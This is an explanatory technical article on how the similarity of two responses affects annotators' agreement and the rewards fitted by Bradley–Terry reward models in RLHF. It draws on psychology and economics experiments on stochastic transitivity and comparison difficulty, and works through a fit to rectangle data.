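# How response similarity affects preference labels and Bradley–Terry reward models

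## How comparison labels become rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. For language models, annotators usually see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these labels to train a second network, the reward model, to give any response a numerical score. They then adjust the language model until its responses score highly. The most common reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which converts how often people prefer one response to another into a difference in score.

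This conversion has a weakness, because people's agreement about a pair can depend on how similar the responses are as well as on how much better one is. When two responses differ in a single sentence, the comparison may be easier because annotators have only that sentence to weigh, or harder because they may not notice it. Either effect would make the scores partly reflect similarity instead of quality alone.

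### The RLHF pipeline

The recipe that became standard comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to a set of prompts, then fine-tuned GPT-3, a model trained to predict internet text, on those answers. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter version of the fine-tuned model, with the last layer removed and a single number as output.

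In the final step, the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to raise the scores. A penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its fine-tuned starting point limits how far training can exploit mistakes in the reward model. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

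Learning from comparisons predates its use in chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the Bradley–Terry model to train simulated robots and Atari players on human choices between video clips one to two seconds long. Today RLHF is one part of a longer training process. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) places it beside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and describes its role as handling style and preferences that are hard to quantify. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which fits the same Bradley–Terry likelihood directly to the language model, with no separate reward model.

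Annotators often grade how strongly they prefer a response, but developers commonly reduce the grades to a winner and a loser before training. Lambert illustrates how noisy such data can be with a screenshot in which ChatGPT showed him two answers with nearly the same content to choose between.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in the 1920s. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each item i has a score r_i, and the probability that i beats j is

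P(i over j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives one half at zero and approaches one as z grows. Turned around, the formula becomes

ln [P / (1 − P)] = r_i − r_j,

so the log-odds of a preference equal the reward gap, the difference between the two scores. If 75% of annotators choose i, the odds are three to one and the reward gap is ln 3, or 1.10. An even split means a gap of 0, a 60% share means 0.41, and a 90% share means 2.20. Only differences carry meaning, because adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

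Training follows from the formula. For a pair in which the annotator preferred response w to response l, the loss is

−ln σ(r_w − r_l).

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores. It falls to 0.29 when the preferred response scores 1.10 higher and rises to 1.39 when it scores 1.10 lower. If 100 people label one pair and 75 choose i, the average loss is −0.75 ln σ(d) − 0.25 ln σ(−d), where d is the reward of i minus the reward of the other response. The slope of this loss is σ(d) − 0.75, which is zero at d = 1.10. The fitted gap is therefore the log-odds of the observed share, regardless of why people chose as they did.

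Real datasets seldom have 100 labels for a pair, and many have only one, so the network has to pool labels across pairs with related features. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that when the score is simply a weighted sum of features, training amounts to a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

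Agreement here means the share of repeated labels of a pair that name the same winner, but published agreement figures can measure something else. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which is the rate at which two people's labels match, not the share who prefer the winner. When three in four annotators prefer i, two annotators drawn at random match only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Using a matching rate in the log-odds formula would therefore understate the reward gap.

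### The noise behind the formula

Hamilton and colleagues collect several derivations of this curve, one of which starts from noisy perception. When a judge compares two responses, each response i has a momentary value equal to its score r_i plus a random error, and the response with the higher value wins. The errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that describes the largest of many random draws.

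Under that distribution (with its location and spread set to the standard values), the probability that j's momentary value falls below some level x is exp(−e^(r_j − x)). The density of i's momentary value at x is e^(r_i − x) · exp(−e^(r_i − x)). Response i wins when it lands at x and j lands below, so one multiplies the two expressions and integrates over all x:

P(i over j) = ∫ e^(r_i − x) · exp(−(e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) e^(−x)) dx = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)).

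Dividing the numerator and denominator of the Bradley–Terry probability e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) by e^(r_i) gives σ(r_i − r_j). Assuming normally distributed errors gives a Thurstonian model instead. In practice, the two models usually give very similar fits.

The derivation needs the errors to be independent and equally spread, and nothing in it refers to likeness between the responses. Replace j with a completely different text that has the same score, and the probability stays where it was. (A reward network does tend to give near-copies similar scores, because it computes them from similar features. That constrains the scores, while the assumed noise keeps the same size.)

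The Bradley–Terry model measures reward gaps in units of the noise in annotators' judgements, so the gaps are comparable only if that noise has the same spread in every comparison. The quality gap between two responses is the difference in value an annotator would see without error. When this gap is 2 and the noise is standard, 88% of labels favour the better response. If the spread of the noise doubles, only 73% do, and the fitted reward gap falls from 2 to 1 although neither response has changed. The model also assumes that the errors on the two responses are independent, which can fail. If an annotator misreads the prompt in a way that raises their scores for two near-copies equally, the error cancels in the comparison, leaving less noise than the model assumes.

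Christiano and colleagues adjusted the standard model by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because people still make some mistakes however large the difference in reward. They used the same 10% for every pair. The standard model also assumes that all annotators share one set of scores, but a 60% preference for one response could come from annotators who each waver or from two groups with fixed and opposite tastes.

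### Quality gap, similarity and agreement

A small invented example keeps the quantities apart. The prompt asks for an account of the first Moon landing.

| Pair of responses | Quality gap | Similarity | Agreement to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same account twice, except that one copy dates the landing to 1959 | Large | Very high | Near 100% if annotators see the wrong date, near 50% if they miss it |
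| The same facts in the same order, reworded | About zero | High | Near 50% |
| An accurate timeline and an accurate story of the astronauts' day | Small for an undecided reader | Low | Near 50% if every reader wavers; otherwise it depends on how many readers like timelines |

If the annotators miss the wrong date, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the near-copies equal rewards, as it does the paraphrases, so a serious error does not lower the reward. If they catch it, agreement might reach 98%, which gives a reward gap of 3.89. Suppose the same wrong date appears in the timeline instead, and annotators compare the timeline with the story. Some readers will weigh the error against a format they like, and agreement might be 80%, a gap of 1.39. Part of that drop may reflect a real judgement that the timeline has merits, and the rest may come from the difficulty of weighing a factual error against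 a style, but the label shares alone cannot separate the two.

### Measuring similarity

Researchers usually measure similarity through embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. *REAL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a study of which response pairs are worth labelling, averages the model's last hidden states over all the tokens (word pieces) of each response and takes the cosine of the two averages. It embeds each response without its prompt. Embedding the prompt and response together gave similarities that shifted during training, while similarities between responses alone hardly changed.

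Edit distance is a cruder measure. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. In the Moon example, the wrong date is one substitution away from the right one. The paraphrases are hundreds of edits apart, though an embedding would put them close together.

Neither measure accounts for how much a difference matters. If one token in a 200-token response gives the wrong date, that token has a weight of 1/200 in the average, so the cosine barely changes, even though the states of later tokens also shift a little. Leaving out the prompt makes this worse, since the prompt often determines which details matter. A high cosine also does not establish that the responses look alike to an annotator reading quickly, and any effect on labels would come from the annotator's perception.

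### Three hypotheses

The simplest hypothesis, which we can call the gap-only hypothesis, is that noise depends only on the quality gap. Bradley–Terry is one version of it. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, describes the wider class that economists call simple scalability, in which a choice probability depends only on the two options' positions on a single utility scale. Under the gap-only hypothesis, agreement should not change with similarity if the quality gap is fixed. We can also test the hypothesis without knowing any quality gaps. If people choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, they must choose A over C at least 80% of the time, because A and C are further apart in quality than either neighbouring pair. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, note that this property, called strong stochastic transitivity, holds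 for a family of score-based models.

The easier-comparison hypothesis is that similarity makes a fixed gap easier to judge. Si writes the general form as

P(i over j) = F((u_i − u_j) / c(i, j)),

where u is utility, F is an increasing function such as σ, and c is the comparison difficulty of the pair. Si's example is a professor choosing a laptop. Two machines that differ only in colour are simple to compare, while machines with different operating systems, speeds and storage are hard, even if the difference in value is the same. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) offers a specific version, which divides the overall value difference by the sum of the differences on each feature. If one answer is 2 points better on accuracy and equal on everything else, the ratio is 2/2, the highest possible. If it is 5 points better on accuracy and 3 points worse on style, the overall difference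 is still 2 but the ratio is 2/8. This hypothesis predicts that agreement rises with similarity at any fixed gap above zero. With no quality gap at all, it stays at one half however alike the responses are.

On the label-flip hypothesis, similarity makes mistakes likelier. A label flip is a recorded preference opposite to the annotator's true one. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the formal version, for pairs of robot movements. If an error-free teacher would choose i with probability T, and a label flips with probability N, then the recorded labels favour i with probability

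T(1 − N) + (1 − T)N,

where N rises as the distance between the two movements shrinks. One of their motivating examples is a small but important detail, a barely visible football, which the teacher overlooks. The same idea turns up in work on language models. Zhang and colleagues expect similar responses to be harder to label correctly, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) makes the flip probability depend on the content and on the relation between the two responses.

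When T is 95%, a flip rate of 20% lowers the recorded share to 77% and the fitted reward gap from 2.94 to 1.21. Agreement should therefore fall towards one half as similarity rises, as long as N stays below one half, the error rate of an annotator who sees no difference and guesses. A 20% flip rate also caps the recorded share at 80%, however large the quality gap, whereas a hard comparison in the easier-comparison model can still approach full agreement if the gap is large enough.

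Similarity could both make responses easier to compare and cause label flips, perhaps for different material. For example, people may miss a one-word difference between two long answers that they would notice between two short ones. Raw agreement rates can't show whether similarity causes flips, because similar responses also tend to be close in quality. The label-flip hypothesis predicts low agreement on similar pairs, but so does the gap-only hypothesis whenever those pairs have smaller quality gaps. Distinguishing the two hypotheses requires pairs whose true difference the experimenter knows in advance, which is why Tversky and Russo asked people to compare the areas of rectangles.

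## Tversky and Russo's rectangle experiment

In an experiment published in 1969, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Edward Russo showed prison inmates in Michigan many pairs of rectangles and asked them to pick the one with the larger area. *Moderate Utility*, by the economists He and Natenzon, reproduces the results for three of the rectangles, called A, B and C here. A is slightly larger than B and C, which have equal areas. B has nearly the same shape as A, and C has a clearly different one.

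The inmates picked A over B 85% of the time, but A over C only 67% of the time. They split evenly between B and C. Because B and C have the same area, the quality gap is the same in both comparisons with A, yet the error rate rose from 15% to 33% when the shapes differed. The easier-comparison hypothesis predicts a change in this direction, whereas the label-flip hypothesis predicts more mistakes on the similar pair.

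Rectangle A is larger than C whatever the inmate likes, so the 33% rate of choosing C over A is an error rate. If a third of annotators choose the weaker of two chatbot answers, some of them may just like it better.

The even split between B and C also rules out the explanation that the inmates as a group overestimated rectangles of C's shape, since they would then have picked C over B more than half the time. But the pooled percentages cannot rule out that some inmates always saw C's shape as larger and others always saw it as smaller. Such illusions would be stable differences between people in perception, not taste.

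### Strong, moderate and weak transitivity

Under the gap-only hypothesis, a single score for each rectangle would determine all three percentages. People split evenly between B and C, so those two would need equal scores, and A would have to beat both equally often. But A was chosen 85% of the time against one and 67% against the other, so the Bradley–Terry model cannot fit all three pairs.

Stochastic transitivity turns this argument into a general test. Take three items i, j and k, where people choose i over j at least half the time and j over k at least half the time. The three versions of the condition differ in how often people must then choose i over k:

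- Weak transitivity requires at least half the time.
- Moderate transitivity requires more often than in the closer of the two other comparisons, unless all three shares are equal.
- Strong transitivity requires at least as often as in the more lopsided of the two other comparisons.

For the rectangles, i is A, j is B and k is C.

| Condition | Required share for A over C | Does 67% satisfy it? |
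|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least 50% | Yes |
| Moderate | More than 50% | Yes |
| Strong | At least 85% | No |

We can also chain the comparisons through C, because C and B tie. A beats C 67% of the time and C beats B 50% of the time, so strong transitivity requires A to beat B at least 67% of the time, and it does. Strong transitivity fails only when the chain starts with the easy comparison (A with B) and the conclusion is about the hard one (A with C).

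Tversky and Russo (1969) proved that strong transitivity holds exactly when some score-based model of this kind fits the choices. They also showed that it is equivalent to independence from irrelevant alternatives, as Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) note in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*. For pairwise choices, independence means that if we rank two items by how often each beats a third, the order is the same whichever third item we use. The rectangles violate this rule. C beats A 33% of the time and B beats A only 15% of the time, so wins against A put C well ahead of B, but B and C tie when compared directly. Anyone who ranks chatbots by their win rates against one baseline model relies on the same property.

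### The bicycle and the pony

The intuition comes from an older thought experiment. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen published a version in 1958, and the best-known telling is by the statistician L. J. Savage. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except for small improvements such as a bell. The child immediately chooses the second bicycle over the first but still hesitates between the second bicycle and the pony.

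The child picks the bicycle with a bell over the plain one 100% of the time, and the plain one over the pony 50% of the time. Strong transitivity would then require the child to pick the bicycle with a bell over the pony every time, while moderate transitivity requires only that the child pick it more than 50% of the time.

The rectangles and the bicycles are easy tests of moderate transitivity, because one comparison in each chain is a tie, which makes the moderate condition barely stricter than the weak one. An experiment on mate choice in frogs, which He and Natenzon also cite, is a harder test. Female túngara frogs chose call B over call A 63% of the time, A over call C 84% of the time, and B over C 69% of the time. The last figure is too low for strong transitivity but above the 63% that moderate transitivity requires. He and Natenzon quote a 1992 review of such experiments, which found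 that choices often satisfy the weak and moderate conditions, with a few exceptions, and frequently violate the strong one.

Moderate transitivity supports more precise predictions than weak transitivity. If people choose i over j 95% of the time and j over k 95% of the time, weak transitivity allows them to choose i over k as little as 51% of the time. Moderate transitivity rules this out. With five items, moderate transitivity permits fewer than one in 17 of the orderings of the choice probabilities that weak transitivity permits.

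### The moderate utility model

The psychologist Henry Halff proposed a formula in 1976 that leaves room for differences in comparability:

P(i over j) = F((u_i − u_j) / d(i, j)).

This is the general form of the easier-comparison hypothesis, where F must satisfy F(x) = 1 − F(−x) so that the two choice probabilities add up to one. Halff also required the comparison difficulty, now written d, to behave like a distance. It is zero only between an item and itself, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, d(i, k) ≤ d(i, j) + d(j, k). So if i is easy to compare with j, and j with k, then i and k cannot be arbitrarily hard to compare.

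If F is Φ, the cumulative normal curve, a share of 85% corresponds to a ratio of 1.04 and a share of 67% to a ratio of 0.44. The value difference is the same in both comparisons, so C must be 2.36 times as far from A as B is. A different F would give a different multiple, but He and Natenzon prove that every version of the model that fits these percentages puts A closer to B than to C.

Their main theorem is that a set of choice probabilities fits the moderate utility model, for some u, d and F, if and only if it is moderately transitive. One direction takes a few lines, and Halff had already found most of it. Suppose people choose i over j and j over k at least half the time, and let s be the smaller of the two ratios (u_i − u_j)/d(i, j) and (u_j − u_k)/d(j, k). Then

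u_i − u_j ≥ s · d(i, j) and u_j − u_k ≥ s · d(j, k).

Adding the two and applying the triangle inequality gives

u_i − u_k ≥ s · [d(i, j) + d(j, k)] ≥ s · d(i, k).

The ratio for i and k is therefore at least s. If the two original ratios differ, one of the first two inequalities is strict, so the ratio for i and k exceeds s. If the two original ratios are equal, the ratio for i and k either exceeds both or equals both. Applying F to these ratios gives moderate transitivity.

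To prove the other direction, He and Natenzon start from any moderately transitive choices and construct values and a distance that reproduce them. Each item's value is its position in the ranking of which items beat which. The distance between two items of different rank is their difference in rank multiplied by a factor, which is larger for pairs where people's choices are closer to 50–50. The factor includes a constant large enough to ensure that the distance satisfies the triangle inequality.

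This construction uses only the choices, so the theorem guarantees that some distance exists, but that distance need not match anything measurable about the items. He and Natenzon observe that it does match in their examples, where options that are close under this distance also have similar measured attributes.

Fitting the model to data requires specifying a distance in advance, because moderate transitivity alone constrains the probabilities too loosely. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that under strong transitivity the error in estimated choice probabilities shrinks as the number of items grows, while under moderate transitivity it can stay above a positive constant.

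### Where the distance could come from

Correlated errors supply one mechanism. Let e_i and e_j be the errors on two items in a Thurstonian model. Both have standard deviation σ, and ρ is the correlation between them. The variance of their difference is

Var(e_i − e_j) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

Item i wins when u_i − u_j exceeds e_j − e_i. Dividing by the standard deviation gives

P(i over j) = Φ((u_i − u_j) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ)))).

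This is the moderate utility model with F = Φ and d equal to the standard deviation of the difference. The triangle inequality holds for d because the standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations.

Shared features produce the correlation between the two errors. If s is the error from judging the features both items have, and t_i and t_j are the errors from judging each item's own features, then e_i = s + t_i and e_j = s + t_j. The difference is t_i − t_j, because s cancels. The correlation ρ is the fraction of the error variance that comes from s. When the items' values differ by 1 and σ = 1, people pick the better item 76% of the time if ρ is 0, 84% if it is 0.5 and 99% if it is 0.9.

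An inmate who overestimates rectangles of A's shape will overestimate A and B by about the same amount, so the errors largely cancel and the comparison still comes out right. Errors on A and C need not cancel in this way. If they are independent, the 85% and 67% shares imply a correlation of about 0.82 between the errors on A and B.

The same percentages would also arise if C's area were harder to judge than B's regardless of which rectangle it was compared with, because a larger error on C alone increases its distance from A. The three rectangles cannot separate these explanations, but a fourth with C's shape and A's area could. People should pick it over C about 85% of the time if correlated errors explain the results, and less often if C is just harder to judge.

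### Choices between lotteries

He and Natenzon find the same pattern in choices between gambles, using data from *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice* (Soltani, De Martino and Camerer, 2012). The participants were 22 male Caltech students, one of whom the researchers excluded for erratic choices. Each student first chose repeatedly between a low-risk gamble, a 70% chance of about $20, and a high-risk gamble, a 30% chance of a prize between $30 and $80. The researchers used these choices to estimate the high-risk prize at which that student would be indifferent between the two gambles.

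In the main task, the student saw slightly varied versions of the two matched gambles and a third gamble, the decoy, for eight seconds. One gamble then disappeared, and the student had two seconds to choose between the remaining two. Soltani and colleagues wanted to know how the decoy shifted preferences within the matched pair, so they analysed only the trials in which the decoy disappeared. In the other third of the trials, one of the matched gambles disappeared instead. They included these trials to disguise the purpose of the task.

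In the choices that He and Natenzon report, a decoy with both a better chance and a better prize than the low-risk gamble beat it 95% of the time, but beat the high-risk gamble only 78% of the time. Against a decoy worse than the low-risk gamble in both respects, the low-risk gamble won 96% of the time and the high-risk gamble only 67%. If the student values the matched gambles equally, each decoy differs in value from both by the same amount, so strong transitivity fails in both cases.

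This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the rectangles. A gamble's value depends on each student's own risk preferences, and the matching was imperfect: most students did not choose the two matched gambles equally often in the main task. The gamble that disappeared may also have affected the choice, which is the influence the experiment was designed to detect. Each decoy was both close to the low-risk gamble and either better or worse than it in every respect, so we cannot tell from the percentages whether closeness or the absence of a trade-off made the choice easy.

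### Similarity, dominance and phone plans

In *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, the first version of *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) treat closeness and the absence of trade-offs as parts of one theory. Their measure is the ratio introduced earlier, the overall value difference divided by the sum of the differences on each feature. One of their examples involves phone plans for a customer who uses 12 gigabytes of data a month.

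| Plan | Monthly fee | Data cost for 12 GB | Total | Ratio when compared with plan 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.50 | $53.40 | $63.90 | – |
| 2 | $11.00 | $40.20 | $51.20 | 12.70 / 13.70 = 0.93 |
| 3 | $32.00 | $19.20 | $51.20 | 12.70 / 55.70 = 0.23 |

Plans 2 and 3 each cost the customer $12.70 less than plan 1. Plan 2 has almost the same monthly fee as plan 1, so the customer can tell it is cheaper from its lower data cost alone. To see that plan 3 is cheaper, the customer has to weigh its much higher monthly fee against its much lower data cost.

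The ratio reaches its maximum of 1 when one option is at least as good as the other on every feature, which economists call dominance. None of the feature differences then cancel, and their sizes add up to the overall difference in value. Two options with a given value difference cannot be closer than this, so dominance is the limiting case of similarity. The measure is a special case of the moderate utility model, with the summed sizes of the feature differences as the distance.

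To test it, Shubatt and Yang recruited people online to choose phone plans for a consumer described to them. The plans had two to four features, such as a device cost and a fee for data. Participants knew the consumer's data use and could earn a bonus based on the money they saved, so every problem had an objectively best answer, as in the rectangle experiment. Each person made 50 choices, with ten of the problems repeated. The researchers collected an average of 37 choices for each of 662 problems.

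People chose the more expensive plan in about 5% of cases when the ratio was highest and in more than 30% when it was lowest. They also changed their answers on about 5% of repeated problems when one plan nearly dominated the other, and more than four times as often at the lowest ratios. The relationship was unchanged after controlling for the exact amount of money at stake. Stable differences in taste cannot explain the inconsistency, because the researchers measured it within each person.

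*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* reports similar results where values are subjective. In nearly 10,000 lottery problems, inconsistency rose from 16% at the highest ratios to almost 30% at the lowest. In 1,097 choices between payments at different dates, it rose from 5% to about 20%. The theory accounts for over 90% of the predictable variation in choice rates for these two kinds of choice, but only 70% for phone plans, so other factors also affected how people compared the plans.

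The phone-plan results broaden the rectangle finding and change its interpretation. Two plans that differ only in data cost, but by a huge amount, do not look much alike, yet their ratio is 1 and the choice is easy. On this account, a comparison is hard when each option has advantages over the other, and similarity helps because it leaves fewer advantages to weigh.

### From areas and lotteries to text

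A rectangle has a measurable area, and a phone plan has a price. Applying these results to chatbot responses requires assuming that each response has a value that annotators would agree on if they made no errors. This is plausible for an arithmetic problem with one right answer, but much less so for a poem. Without an independent measure of value, lower agreement on dissimilar responses might reflect smaller gaps in value or differing tastes.

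The correlated-error mechanism also assumes that annotators make the same error on the same material in both responses. People see two rectangles side by side in one glance, but they read two long answers one after the other. They may read a shared paragraph carefully the first time and skim it the second, so their errors on that paragraph would differ and not cancel.

Text has no natural list of features. In the phone-plan experiment, the researchers knew every feature and its worth, and they used those worths as weights in the distance. The cosine of two embeddings has no such weights. It can be low for two answers in different styles even when one is better in every way, although such a pair should be easy to compare according to the trade-off account. Using cosine as the distance in a moderate utility model therefore assumes that it tracks the trade-offs annotators face.

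Some evidence suggests that choices about text also violate strong transitivity, at least when language models make them. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found violations when models picked the funnier of two jokes. They favour a mixture of several consistent rankings as the explanation and mention correlated noise only as an alternative.

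The assumption most likely to fail is that annotators notice the difference. Under the correlated-error formula, accuracy approaches 100% as the responses become more alike while the gap stays fixed. Under the phone-plan theory, any dominant option is maximally easy to pick, however small its advantage. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* acknowledges that dominance is easier to see in some cases than in others, which its measure ignores. A phone plan lists each fee as a separate number, but annotators reading text can easily miss the one respect in which an answer is worse, such as the wrong date in the Moon example.

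## A Bradley–Terry fit to the rectangle data

No set of scores can reproduce all three of Tversky and Russo's percentages, but a reward model trained on such labels still produces scores. With only three rectangles, we can calculate those scores. As before, A is the largest, B is close to A in shape, and C matches B only in area.

| Comparison | Share choosing the first | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
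| A over B | 85% | 1.735 |
| A over C | 67% | 0.708 |
| B over C | 50% | 0 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model each log-odds is a difference of two scores, so the first and third must add up to the second:

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) = r_A − r_C.

The data give 1.735 on the left and 0.708 on the right, a mismatch of about 1.03. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that this check is the only one needed, because scores that reproduce the log-odds exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. If the percentages are the true choice probabilities, collecting more labels will not remove the mismatch.

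### Solving for the scores

We can set B's score to 0 and write a and c for the scores of A and C. For a single pair, the slope of the loss is the predicted share minus the observed share. If people make each of the three comparisons equally often, the total loss is lowest where these slopes cancel for every rectangle:

σ(a) + σ(a − c) = 0.85 + 0.67 = 1.52 (for A)

σ(c) + σ(c − a) = 0.50 + 0.33 = 0.83 (for C)

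Each equation sets a rectangle's predicted wins equal to its actual wins, and B's equation follows from the other two. The solution is a = 1.290 and c = 0.265.

| Comparison | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 85% | 78.4% |
| A over C | 67% | 73.6% |
| C over B | 50% | 56.6% |

B and C are equal, but the fit ranks C higher because C beat A more often than B did. C won more often because people found its shape hard to compare with A's. The Bradley–Terry model has no term for the difficulty of a comparison, so the extra wins raise C's estimated quality.

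*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that, for any number of responses, the fitted scores have the same order as the average win rates when the data contain equal numbers of every comparison. Voting theorists call ranking by average win rate the Borda count. C's average is 41.5% and B's is 32.5%, so the fit ranks C higher. If the results against A stayed the same, the fit would rank B higher only if people chose B over C more than 59% of the time.

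The table shows that the fit understates how often A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 6.6 percentage points. Shifting all three shares by the same amount around this loop gives each rectangle as many extra wins in one comparison as it loses in the other, so the shift cancels out of the equations. A population whose true shares were 78.4%, 73.6% and 56.6% would produce exactly the same rewards as the inmates.

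### How the choice of pairs changes the error

Reward-model datasets rarely contain equal numbers of every comparison, and they leave out many pairs entirely. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that annotators typically compare each response with only one other, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons.

Suppose people compare A with B and A with C, but never B with C. The model now fits the data perfectly, because it has two score differences to match two log-odds. A scores 1.735 above B and 0.708 above C, so C scores 1.03 above B. The reward model would therefore predict that 74% of people choose C over B, but half do. You couldn't detect this mistake from the training loss or from the accuracy on new labels of the same two pairs, because the model predicts those labels as well as any model could.

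A theorem by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explains why the choice of pairs has this effect. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a share p of people choose the first response and the model predicts q, the divergence is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

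The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. To prove the theorem, Pukdee and colleagues group the labels by pair. The average loss on a pair is the entropy of its labels, which doesn't depend on the scores, plus the divergence between the observed and predicted shares. The training loss is therefore a constant plus the average of these divergences, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. Training finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities with the smallest average divergence from the observed ones. Mathematicians call this a projection of the observed probabilities.

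A pair that never appears has zero weight, so an error on it adds nothing to the loss. The next table applies the theorem to the rectangles, with B's score fixed at 0.

| Comparisons in the data | Score of A | Score of C | Predicted share choosing C over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and A–C only | 1.73 | 1.03 | 74% |
| All three, B–C a tenth as often as the others | 1.59 | 0.80 | 69% |
| All three equally often | 1.29 | 0.27 | 57% |
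| All three, B–C ten times as often as the others | 1.17 | 0.03 | 51% |
| A–B and B–C only | 1.73 | 0 | 50% |
| A–C and B–C only | 0.71 | 0 | 50% |

Comparing B and C directly shrinks the false gap, and making ten times as many of those comparisons nearly removes it. Leaving out either comparison with A removes the gap completely, but A's lead is then 1.73 or 0.71, depending on which comparison remains. The rows differ only in the pairs that people saw, not in how they judged any rectangle.

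Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem on synthetic data with 16 items. They started from choice probabilities that a Bradley–Terry model fits exactly, then shifted them around loops of three items, just as the inmates' shares are shifted. With 131,072 comparisons, the rewards fitted to the original and the shifted data had both moved close to the same target. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points on the original data but only to 6.6 points on the shifted data, which a Bradley–Terry model can't fit exactly however many labels there are.

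They also show that the Bradley–Terry model fits if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently from two separate sources. They warn that editing a rejected response to create the preferred one strongly violates this condition. Such pairs are also near-copies by design, so both effects of similarity could be strong in them. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the model could still happen to fit a dataset of edited pairs.

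### Label flips on similar pairs

The rectangle data illustrate the easier-comparison hypothesis. If similarity causes label flips instead, the error runs the other way. With a true gap of Δ on the Bradley–Terry scale and a flip rate of ε, the label-flip formula gives the better response a recorded share of

p = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ).

For a true gap of 1, the higher-scoring item is preferred in σ(Δ) = 73.1% of labels when none are flipped. A flip rate of 5% lowers this share to 70.8%, and a rate of 30% lowers it to 59.2%. The fitted gap is the log-odds of this share.

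| True gap | Fitted gap with 5% flips | Fitted gap with 30% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2.82 | 0.83 |

If the rate is 5% for dissimilar pairs and 30% for similar pairs, a gap of 5 between near-copies produces a smaller fitted gap than a gap of 1 between dissimilar responses. The wrong date in the Moon example would then lower a response's reward less than a minor weakness that annotators can easily see.

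Flips in one pair of responses can also distort the fitted scores for pairs with few flips. Suppose three responses are arranged like the rectangles, with A better than both B and C by 1, B and C equal, and only A and B alike. With flip rates of 30% for A–B and 5% for A–C, people record A as better 59.2% of the time against B and 70.8% against C. If all three pairs are compared equally often, the fit gives C a score of 0, B 0.16 and A 0.70. B, the inferior near-copy of A, gets too much reward, whereas rectangle B got too little. If B and C are never compared, B's false lead over C grows to 0.51.

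The two effects can also hide each other. If 26% of the labels on the A–B rectangle pair had flipped, the 85% share would have fallen to 67%, the same as for A–C. The loop would then have closed, so a Bradley–Terry model would have fitted all three shares even though similarity was changing the A–B labels in two ways.

Similarity may therefore have an effect even when a loop closes, but an open loop shows that no scores can reproduce the choice probabilities. Xing tested for open loops in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a Bradley–Terry model was true. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The difference was less clear when Xing counted ties as half a win for each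 side.

The misfit reduced predictive accuracy by only about 0.003 bits per vote. Each item in this test is a whole language model, and the votes pool many prompts and people, so the loops could come from the pooling rather than from difficulty in comparing particular answers.

### Close responses and hidden differences

Xing attributes such loops to limited attention. In the simplest version of the model, the log-odds for a pair equal β times the true gap, where β measures how much attention the comparison receives. Small log-odds can therefore mean either a small gap or little attention. This version is the moderate utility model with β in place of one over the distance, F set to the logistic function, and no triangle inequality. The full version adds a term for habits such as favouring the first answer shown.

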